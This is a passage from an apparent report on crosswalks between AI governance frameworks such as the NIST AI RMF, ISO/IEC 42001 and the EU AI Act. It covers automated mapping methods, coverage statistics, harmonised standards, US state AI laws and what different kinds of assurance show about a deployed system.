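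*RegDivergence-101* (2026) suggests that telling whether two rules agree or diverge is harder than spotting that one does not address the subject. Two people sorted 101 pairs of life-science rules from different jurisdictions into these three categories. The kappa between the two was 0.85 overall, 0.98 for spotting that a rule did not address the subject, and about 0.8 for telling agreement from divergence. Neither had formal credentials in regulatory affairs, and they worked from different instructions, so the figures may not carry over to experts.

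No published study appears to have measured how closely people agree when they map AI governance frameworks to each other. Butt and colleagues plan to test this for their unified transport controls. Nobody yet knows how much of Microsoft's crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 a second expert would reproduce.

### Matching by text similarity

The oldest automated approach treats mapping as a search problem. It usually works like this:

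1. A model converts each requirement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, as *Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models* (2024) explains.
2. A program scores each pair, often by cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b, this is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
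3. The program keeps the pairs that score above a threshold.
4. An expert accepts or rejects each one.

Lowering the threshold catches more real links but gives the expert more false ones to reject. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Unveil the Role of Windows Common Configuration* (2026) describes a search for links between 612 Windows settings and a security standard for industrial systems. With a threshold of 0.68 and at most ten suggestions per setting, the program proposed 3,020 links. Two of the researchers labelled each one "yes", "no" or "maybe" and recorded their reasons.

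A high similarity score is better evidence that two provisions cover the same topic than that they require the same thing. For example, the two conflicting rules on chatbot conversations, one to keep them for a year and the other to delete them after 30 days, would probably score highly.

In *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts*, Schroeder (2026) tried to improve matching by adding the reasoning behind each requirement. A language model split requirements into parts, including what an organisation must do, the facts that make it necessary, and the principle that connects the two. A classifier then compared the parts as well as the full texts.

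The data came from NIST's online catalogue, where experts had linked security rules for the North American electricity grid to the Cybersecurity Framework. Schroeder kept 198 links of at least moderate strength and added 198 pairs that the experts had not linked. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are right) with recall (the share of right links that the program finds):

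F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the added reasoning, the classifier's average F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on Cybersecurity Framework outcomes it had not seen in training. When Schroeder held back the electricity rules instead, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.77, a gain that could be due to chance. A smaller set of features gave a similar gain that was statistically significant.

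These scores would be much worse in a real mapping, because half of Schroeder's pairs were links and a real mapping would have a far smaller share. A program that finds 79% of real links and wrongly accepts 21% of unrelated pairs has an F1 score of 0.79 on evenly balanced data. Mapping the AI RMF to Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 involves 2,736 pairs. If 100 of them were real links, the program would find 79 of those and add about 550 false ones, so only one suggestion in eight would be right. The error rate in a real mapping might be lower, since Schroeder deliberately chose many unrelated pairs that looked alike. The labels are also uncertain, because experts hadn't linked the 198 negative pairs but may not have considered and rejected each one. Schroeder also had no second set of expert answers to show how well people would score.

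### Asking a language model

A language model can assess whether two requirements are related and give a reason. Hamer and colleagues gave models one task and one attack at a time and asked, in wording based on NIST's mapping method, for a yes or no on whether the task would counter the attack. To choose a model, they tested three, with and without a worked example in the prompt, on 150 pairs that two of the researchers had already judged. They chose GPT-4o-mini without the example. It matched the two researchers' answers on 82% of the pairs, at 3% of the other models' cost.

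That leaves 27 wrong answers in 150. The 82% is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the 150 were real links, because a model that always answered "no" would score well if few were. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so current ones may do better.

*Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026) reports similar results on a related task, choosing and adapting security controls under Ukrainian regulations. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the expert directly on 75% of decisions, and another 15% of controls needed only minor edits. An expert who has to check every answer to find the bad ones may save less time than these figures suggest, although editing a draft with written reasons is usually quicker than starting afresh.

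### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

An ontology defines the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. An AI ontology might specify that a system has a purpose, that a purpose can create a risk, and that a control reduces a risk. A knowledge graph records particular facts in that structure, such as "the Monday review reduces the risk of invented refund policies".

To map two frameworks this way, someone translates each requirement into short statements in the ontology's terms. A program can then list every requirement about log files, for example, whatever the original documents call them. *Ontological Mapping of Information Security Best-Practice Guidelines* used this approach to map a French and a German security standard to one security ontology.

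Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2022) built AIRO, an ontology of AI risks, from the proposed EU AI Act and the ISO 31000 family of risk standards. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) put terms and requirements from the AI Act and ISO management system standards into open knowledge graphs to find where following a standard would not be enough to comply with the law.

The method makes each link traceable and can reveal conflicts that comparing text for similarity can miss. If both rules on chatbot conversations state a retention period in days, a program can detect that 365 and 30 are incompatible. But people or models still have to translate the requirements, and they can disagree about the translation as they would about a direct link. An ontology is also a kind of hub, so a requirement that it has no terms for will be left out of the comparison.

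### Checking a system against several laws

The PASTA tool uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five policies: the EU AI Act, the GDPR, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a proposed Canadian act. This resembles drawing a crosswalk because it involves judging whether two texts correspond, but PASTA doesn't link the policies to each other. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that a full check takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

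They asked three lawyers to score 324 pairs, each consisting of a section of a system description and an article of law. The lawyers rated how relevant the section was to the article and how badly it violated the article, both from 0 to 5. The researchers then compared PASTA's scores with the median of the lawyers' scores:

| | Relevance | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency among the lawyers (1 is perfect) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
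| Rank correlation between PASTA and the lawyers (1 is the same order) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| PASTA's scores within one point of the lawyers' | 87% | 94% |

The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because low violation scores were common and a tool could match many of them by rating everything as minor. PASTA tended to underestimate serious violations. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but a company that wants to avoid breaking the law would be safer overestimating them. The 324 pairs covered only the EU AI Act and the California law, so PASTA's accuracy on the other three is unknown. The lawyers' ratings were also only moderately consistent, so their median is an uncertain standard.

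In a separate study, 12 AI practitioners spent an average of 28 minutes describing a system of their own, then explored PASTA's report on it. They gave the tool a usability score of 73.5, where 68 is average, and half found obligations they had not considered before. The study measured ease of use and confidence, not whether the systems complied. One participant said they might deal with a flagged problem by deleting it from the description.

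### Coverage needs a direction and a unit

Crosswalk providers often summarise a mapping as a coverage percentage, which is the share of one framework's elements that have a counterpart in the other. The result depends on which framework is being counted. Hamer and colleagues' mapping has two coverage figures in each version:

| Version | Links | Attack techniques with a task | Tasks with an attack technique |
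|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 251 | 94 of 203 (46%) | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| 1.1 | 330 | 136 of 203 (67%) | 43 of 73 (59%) |

The 79 new links raised one percentage by 21 points and the other by 1 point, so quoting either figure alone would misrepresent how much had changed.

The unit of count matters as much. The commercial site TheArtOfService has pages comparing the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk. TheArtOfService's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs ISO/IEC 23894:2023* gives a coverage of 1%, and TheArtOfService's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 vs NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* gives 33%. It would be natural to put the gap down to direction, but the two pages divide the documents differently:

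| | From the AI RMF | From ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Items counted in the AI RMF | 72 | 31 |
| Items counted in ISO/IEC 23894 | 110 | 33 |
| Items with a counterpart | 1 of 72 | 11 of 33 |
| Coverage | 1% | 33% |

The pages also draw on databases of different sizes, with about 306,000 mappings in one and 820,000 in the other, so they probably date from different times. On the page with the 33% figure, the heading gives 32 mapped controls and one gap, but the text gives 11 mapped controls and 22 gaps. The 32 seems to be the number of links, several of which start from the same item. Subtracting 32 from the 33 controls would produce the single "gap".

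TheArtOfService warns that the 1% counts candidate links that nobody has reviewed. Neither figure is evidence of how much the two documents have in common. In NIST's 2023 table, which counts whole functions, all four functions of the AI RMF have counterparts in the ISO document, so a reader could just as well call the coverage 100%.

Pooling several frameworks creates another difficulty. *AspisAI* (2026) reports 88.5% coverage because 23 of the 26 requirements its developers selected have a counterpart in at least one other standard. The figure covers a selection, and it doesn't show how well any single standard matches another. A useful coverage statement would be more like "46 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories have at least one link of the type 'equal' or 'subset of' to the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001". (The 46 is invented.)

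### Keeping a mapping current

A crosswalk applies only to particular editions of its sources. Niemann, Wellßow and colleagues (2024) had to account for differences between the 2013 and 2022 editions of ISO/IEC 27002 when they compared security standards for electricity networks in *Cyber Security in the Smart Grid*. Ruohonen and colleagues limit their mapping to the situation in May 2025 because ATT&CK keeps growing.

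Updating a crosswalk can take years. INCITS supplied the revision that replaced NIST's first crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 on 14 August 2025, about two and a half years after NIST's draft. NIST still lists the old table, labelled "superseded", so a company that cited it can find it and see that there is a newer one. The list doesn't explain which rows changed or why, so anyone who relied on the draft has to compare the two tables and then revisit every internal control that depends on a changed row. That is quick with four rows, but it would take much longer with a crosswalk of all 72 subcategories.

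When a source changes, the mapper can save work by first mapping the old edition to the new one. What follows depends on the kind of change:

| Change to a requirement | What the mapper has to redo |
|---|---|
| New number, same text | Correct the reference |
| New wording | Judge each of its links again and look for new ones |
| Split into two | Decide which part each link belongs to |
| Added | Compare it with every element of the other document |
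| Deleted | Remove its links and check whether they leave a gap |

If NIST added one subcategory to the AI RMF, for example, a mapper would have to consider 38 new pairs for Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, instead of all 2,736. But the addition would also affect every other crosswalk to the AI RMF, and any chains, unified controls and coverage percentages built on those crosswalks. A change to one of the other documents usually affects far fewer crosswalks.

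Version numbers help readers see how much has changed. Hamer and colleagues record each release's date and the editions of both sources, and note that version 1.1 added links without altering old ones, but one paragraph about version 1.1 still has the coverage figures from version 1.0. On NIST's list, the Microsoft crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one without a date.

It also helps to record which details the mapper could not confirm. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding tool, maps its controls to 17 frameworks. It labels the ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers "unverified" because they came from secondary summaries of the standard, which ISO sells. The same label would have been useful in several of the AI crosswalks that give wrong ISO numbers.

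Machine-readable formats can automate some of this checking. NIST's online reference tool exports its security frameworks as spreadsheets or as JSON, a text format that programs can read. According to Scarfone and colleagues, NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) uses set relationships such as "subset of" to support automated assessment of controls. If each link also lists the edition of both sources, a program can flag the links that need review when a new edition appears. It could also prevent AI Verify's old item 9.5 from being linked to the new one, which covers a different subject, but it can't determine whether a reworded requirement still means the same thing.

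The revision of the AI RMF will be the next large test of whether crosswalks are kept current, and NIST's conditions for listing a crosswalk set no deadline for updating it after the revision.

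## What a mapping proves to an auditor or a regulator

A bank that keeps its crosswalks up to date can show an auditor which of its records bear on each requirement. This saves the auditor some searching, but the auditor still has to read the records and decide whether they meet the requirement. A regulator also has to check whether the law gives the mapped framework any weight. In the EU that depends on what the Commission has published in the Official Journal, and in the US on the wording of each state's statute.

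### Three differences that remain after mapping

Dhiman accepts that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act overlap enough to share one set of controls, but argues that the usual tables make them look interchangeable. They differ in three ways that no rewording of the rows can remove:

| | EU AI Act | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law, with fines of up to 7% of global turnover | Voluntary guidance, with no certificate | Voluntary standard, with certificates from outside bodies |
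| What it governs | An AI system, and the companies that supply or use it | The management of risk over a system's life | An organisation's management system |
| How it defines risk | By a legal list of purposes | By assessment and measurement in context | By the organisation's own assessment of risks and impacts |

A record's legal status determines who can rely on it. A business customer may accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as enough reason to sign a contract, but the authority that enforces the AI Act can't accept it as proof that a product is lawful. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as such proof "a category error with liability consequences".

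The documents in a crosswalk govern different things, so one record is rarely enough evidence for a whole row. A bank might have a data quality policy for all its models, which is a control on the organisation. Article 10 of the Act concerns the data used for a particular system, so the bank also needs a record for each high-risk model. The policy can therefore link to many system records, each of which can support several requirements.

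Dhiman describes the AI RMF less consistently than the other two. One of the paper's tables lists the framework's subject as the risk management function, and another lists it as the AI system in its social and technical setting. Both are defensible, so a mapper should note which subject each row covers.

### One credit-scoring model, three verdicts

Credit scoring is one of Dhiman's two worked examples, and it is on the Act's list of high-risk purposes in Annex III. Suppose a bank tests its model and finds that it predicts defaults well, treats similar applicants alike and has not drifted for six months. The bank might record these verdicts:

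| Framework | Verdict | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Credit scoring is on the list | A new purpose for the model, or a change in the law |
| AI RMF | Modest remaining risk | The test results, given how the bank uses the model | New results, or a different group of applicants |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Acceptable, with quarterly monitoring | The risk is within limits that the bank's managers set | A new limit, or an incident |

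All three verdicts can be right at once. The good test results help the bank show that the model is accurate, which the Act requires, but the bank must still meet its duties on documentation, logging and human oversight. If it averaged the verdicts into a single "medium", its staff could not tell from that rating that those duties applied.

The refund chatbot is the opposite case. Its purpose isn't on the list, so the shop has only a transparency duty under the Act. But if the manager finds ten invented policies in 100 conversations, the measured risk to customers is considerable. A shop that relied only on the legal classification would have little reason to keep checking.

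### What a shared control library can still save

Dhiman's answer is to share the work and keep the verdicts apart. The proposed method has four steps:

1. List every AI system and record its legal class under the Act.
2. Write a reusable set of controls for each level of risk, with the details that vary between countries kept separate.
3. Choose records that can serve certification, internal risk management and the law together.
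4. Update the controls as the systems and the rules change.

For the credit-scoring model, the shared records would be the model's documentation, tests of bias and performance, decision logs, and an assessment of its effects on people's fundamental rights. The bank would test for bias once and use the same report three times, but each reader would have a different question:

| Reader | What they would want to know from the bias report |
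|---|---|
| ISO auditor | Did the bank follow its own procedure and act on the results? |
| Business partner who asked for AI RMF alignment | Did the bank measure bias in the setting where it uses the model? |
| Authority enforcing the AI Act | Does this model, with this data, meet the legal requirements? |

A report that leaves out the model's version number could satisfy the ISO auditor and still be useless to the authority.

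When the EU postponed its high-risk duties in 2026, a bank that kept the legal details separate from its controls would have had to change a date in its register but could have left the controls alone. Dhiman groups the controls into eight subjects, such as data governance and human oversight, that should stay the same when deadlines and annexes change.

Dhiman has not measured the saving, though it is plausible because running a bias test is usually more work than filing the report in three places. Dhiman proposes to count duplicated controls and records in a real portfolio and compare them with separate programmes. The taxonomy is based on reading documents and has not been tried on real systems. Dhiman also assumes a large company with cloud-based software and central security and compliance teams. Some of the mapping needs checking. For example, like UGAF-ITS, it cites human oversight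 controls that Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have under that name.

### How a European standard gains legal weight

Dhiman states that a shared library can't turn a certificate into legal conformity. EU law has a separate mechanism for establishing conformity. Since 1985, under what the European Ombudsman calls the "New Approach", EU laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate but leaves standards to set out how a provider can choose and test a level of accuracy.

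Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The presumption applies only if the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A standard on logging could therefore support a presumption about logging but not one about human oversight.

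A standard reaches that point in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write it.
2. Their joint committee on AI drafts the text and adds an annex that links its clauses to articles of the Act.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft and normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

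The annex is also a crosswalk. Unlike the tables on NIST's list, it helps establish which legal requirements the standard covers, and consultants appointed by the Commission check it.

A presumption makes a provider's position easier to defend, but an authority can still investigate the system and show that it breaks the law. A provider can comply without using a harmonised standard, but then has to explain from its own evidence how the system meets each requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes codes of practice as similar practical tools, but adds that the presumption is "unique to harmonised standards".

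### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate falls short

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard and has not been through these steps. The Commission's FAQ explains that the European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, so in principle they could have started from ISO/IEC 42001. Instead, they wrote their own quality management standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026 and called it the first standard to support the Act. The decision to write it suggests that the committee didn't consider ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient for the Act.

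A brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, lists requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It then describes two ways to ensure that a system meets them, a quality management system and a conformity assessment before the product goes on the market. This distinction helps explain why a company could meet the ISO standard and still sell a model whose training data did not meet Article 10.

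EN 18286 doesn't close that gap by itself either. It sets requirements for the provider's quality management system, which is the subject of Article 17. The presumption in Article 40 covers the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40 leaves it unclear whether EN 18286 could support a presumption at all, even after the Commission cites it.

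CEN-CENELEC calls the standard "harmonized", but its announcement doesn't mention a reference in the Official Journal. iTeh Standards labelled it "Not Harmonized" in a catalogue entry from shortly before publication, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A provider should check the Official Journal for the reference before relying on the standard in a dispute.

Few other parts of the set are ready. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development. The major publications it lists are:

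| Publication | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for the AI Act | Standard |
| EN 18274:2026 | Skills of professional AI ethicists | Standard |
| TR 17894:2024 | Conformity assessment of AI | Technical report |
| TR 18115:2024 | Data governance and quality | Technical report |
| TR 18145:2025 | Environmentally sustainable AI | Technical report |

Technical reports only give information, so none of these five sets requirements for the accuracy, data or security of a particular system. CEN-CENELEC expects further standards to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Until those standards exist, a bank with an ISO certificate can reuse its procedures and records but has to make its own legal argument for its credit-scoring model.

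### How late standards moved the deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | A new request moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC allow some AI standards to skip the formal vote |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which includes a delay to the high-risk duties |
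| 7 May 2026 | EU negotiators agree on it |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the high-risk purposes in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

A presentation from the Council of the EU projected delivery of the standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, while the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Under that earlier timetable, providers would have had little or no time to apply the standards before the duties began.

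The duties for Annex III systems now start 16 months later than planned. Dhiman reports that the slow arrival of standards was one stated reason for the delay, and that the proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other tools. The change is already law, since the Commission's online text of the Act, including the page *Article 32*, incorporates the amendments as at 27 July 2026.

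Companies that map their controls to the first edition of an accelerated standard will probably have to revise the mapping fairly soon. If national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage and skip the formal vote, the committee leaves their comments for the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

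### State laws that name a framework

American legislators have taken a shorter route, which is to name a framework in the statute itself. In SB 24-205, its original AI law, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave companies a defence against enforcement by the state's attorney general. Summaries often describe it as protection for anyone who follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, but the conditions were stricter. A company had to:

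- discover a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review
- cure the violation
- otherwise comply with the latest AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that was recognised and at least substantially equivalent to the law, or with one that the attorney general had designated

The company also had to prove all of this, and the defence didn't apply to claims under other laws. An ISO certificate would have been useful evidence for half of the third condition. The AI RMF half was harder to prove because NIST issues no certificates. The law also specified the "latest" version, so a crosswalk to version 1.0 would have stopped being enough the day NIST released a revision.

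The same law used frameworks more loosely elsewhere. Companies that used high-risk systems needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. They could also reuse an impact assessment written for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". Mappers make a similar judgement when they compare two requirements, but under this law the attorney general could disagree with the company's judgement.

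Colorado has since replaced the law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which mentions neither NIST nor ISO and gives no defence to organisations that follow a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* confirms that the defences are gone, along with the duties to run a risk management programme and assess impacts every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

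Under the new rules, a bank that turns down a loan partly because of a credit score has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. It must offer the applicant a human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. If the attorney general thinks the bank can cure a violation, the bank normally gets 60 days to do so. A crosswalk to the AI RMF might help the bank find its records of model versions and changes, but it gives the bank no legal protection.

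Colorado's new law lets one document serve two legal purposes. A lender that sends a rejected applicant the notice required by federal credit law doesn't have to send another if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. As with a careful unified control, the notice qualifies because of its contents, not its title.

Texas law still refers to a framework. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant isn't liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. Testing and outside feedback count whether or not the defendant follows a framework, but an internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

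The statute's protection is narrower than in the summary by Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, which extends it to anyone who substantially complies with the AI RMF or a similar standard. If the attorney general found a violation that the company had missed, even perfect compliance with the AI RMF would not meet the statute's condition. Only the state can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The statute names the Generative AI Profile, which suits a chatbot much better than a credit-scoring model. The owner of a credit-scoring model would probably have to rely on "another" recognised framework.

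### Published frameworks and audits for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of the most advanced models. The developers covered must publish their own frontier safety framework and comply with it. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois.

California's SB 53 mentions standards but makes none of them compulsory. The digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* says that a large developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. The California Governor's office (2025) summarises the same duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" them. The difference matters because a developer could honestly describe its approach in a few paragraphs and have adopted very little. A crosswalk from its framework to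 ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF would let readers check the description row by row.

New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on the developer's own published framework and has no audit requirement. In Illinois, SB 315 encourages developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures but doesn't require it, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. Developers there must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part.

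Illinois's audit requirement is new in US law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to MS Law Group's description of the bill before the governor signed it, the auditor examines whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company then publishes a summary.

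This partly solves the problem of controls that exist only on paper, because someone from outside has to examine what the company does. But the auditor mainly judges the company against a document the company wrote. Many frontier frameworks scored poorly against established risk management practice, so a developer with vague promises could find it easier to pass than one with precise limits. A crosswalk would help readers of the audit summary by showing which parts of a recognised standard the developer never promised to meet.

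### What each kind of assurance shows about a deployed system

A European technical report on conformity assessment separates what an assessor examines from how they examine it. As iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the report, the object may be a system, its data, a claim, an organisation or a person, and the activity may be testing, inspection, verification or certification. Crosswalks usually leave out both details. For the bank's credit-scoring model, they make a large difference:

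| Kind of assurance | Who judges | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared alignment with the AI RMF | The bank | The bank is willing to make the claim | Whether the records support it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accredited outside body | The management system met the standard, within the certificate's scope | Whether this model is in scope, and whether it is accurate or fair |
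| Audit report | An internal or outside auditor | How far the bank's conduct met stated criteria during a certain period | Whether the criteria were demanding, and what happened afterwards |
| Test result | Whoever ran the test | How one version of the model behaved on certain data | Other versions and other data, and whether anyone acted on the result |

A self-declaration can still carry legal weight. Dhiman notes critics' concern that conformity assessment under the AI Act relies heavily on providers assessing themselves. The resulting declaration differs from a claim of AI RMF alignment mainly in that an authority can demand the technical file behind it and penalise the provider if the system doesn't comply.

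Test results are the most direct evidence about a system, but people easily read too much into them. Suppose the shop's manager reads 100 randomly chosen conversations and finds no invented refund policies. If the chatbot invented a policy in 3% of conversations, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore makes a rate above 3% unlikely, but in a shop with 5,000 conversations a week, the chatbot could still give up to 150 customers an invented policy each week. To lower the limit from 3% to 0.3%, the manager would need to read about 1,000 conversations and find no invented policies.

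Some evidence also goes out of date sooner than the rest. If the bank retrains its credit-scoring model in March, its ISO certificate is still valid and last year's audit report is still an accurate account of last year. But the bias test from February describes a model the bank no longer uses, even though every link to it in the crosswalk still works.
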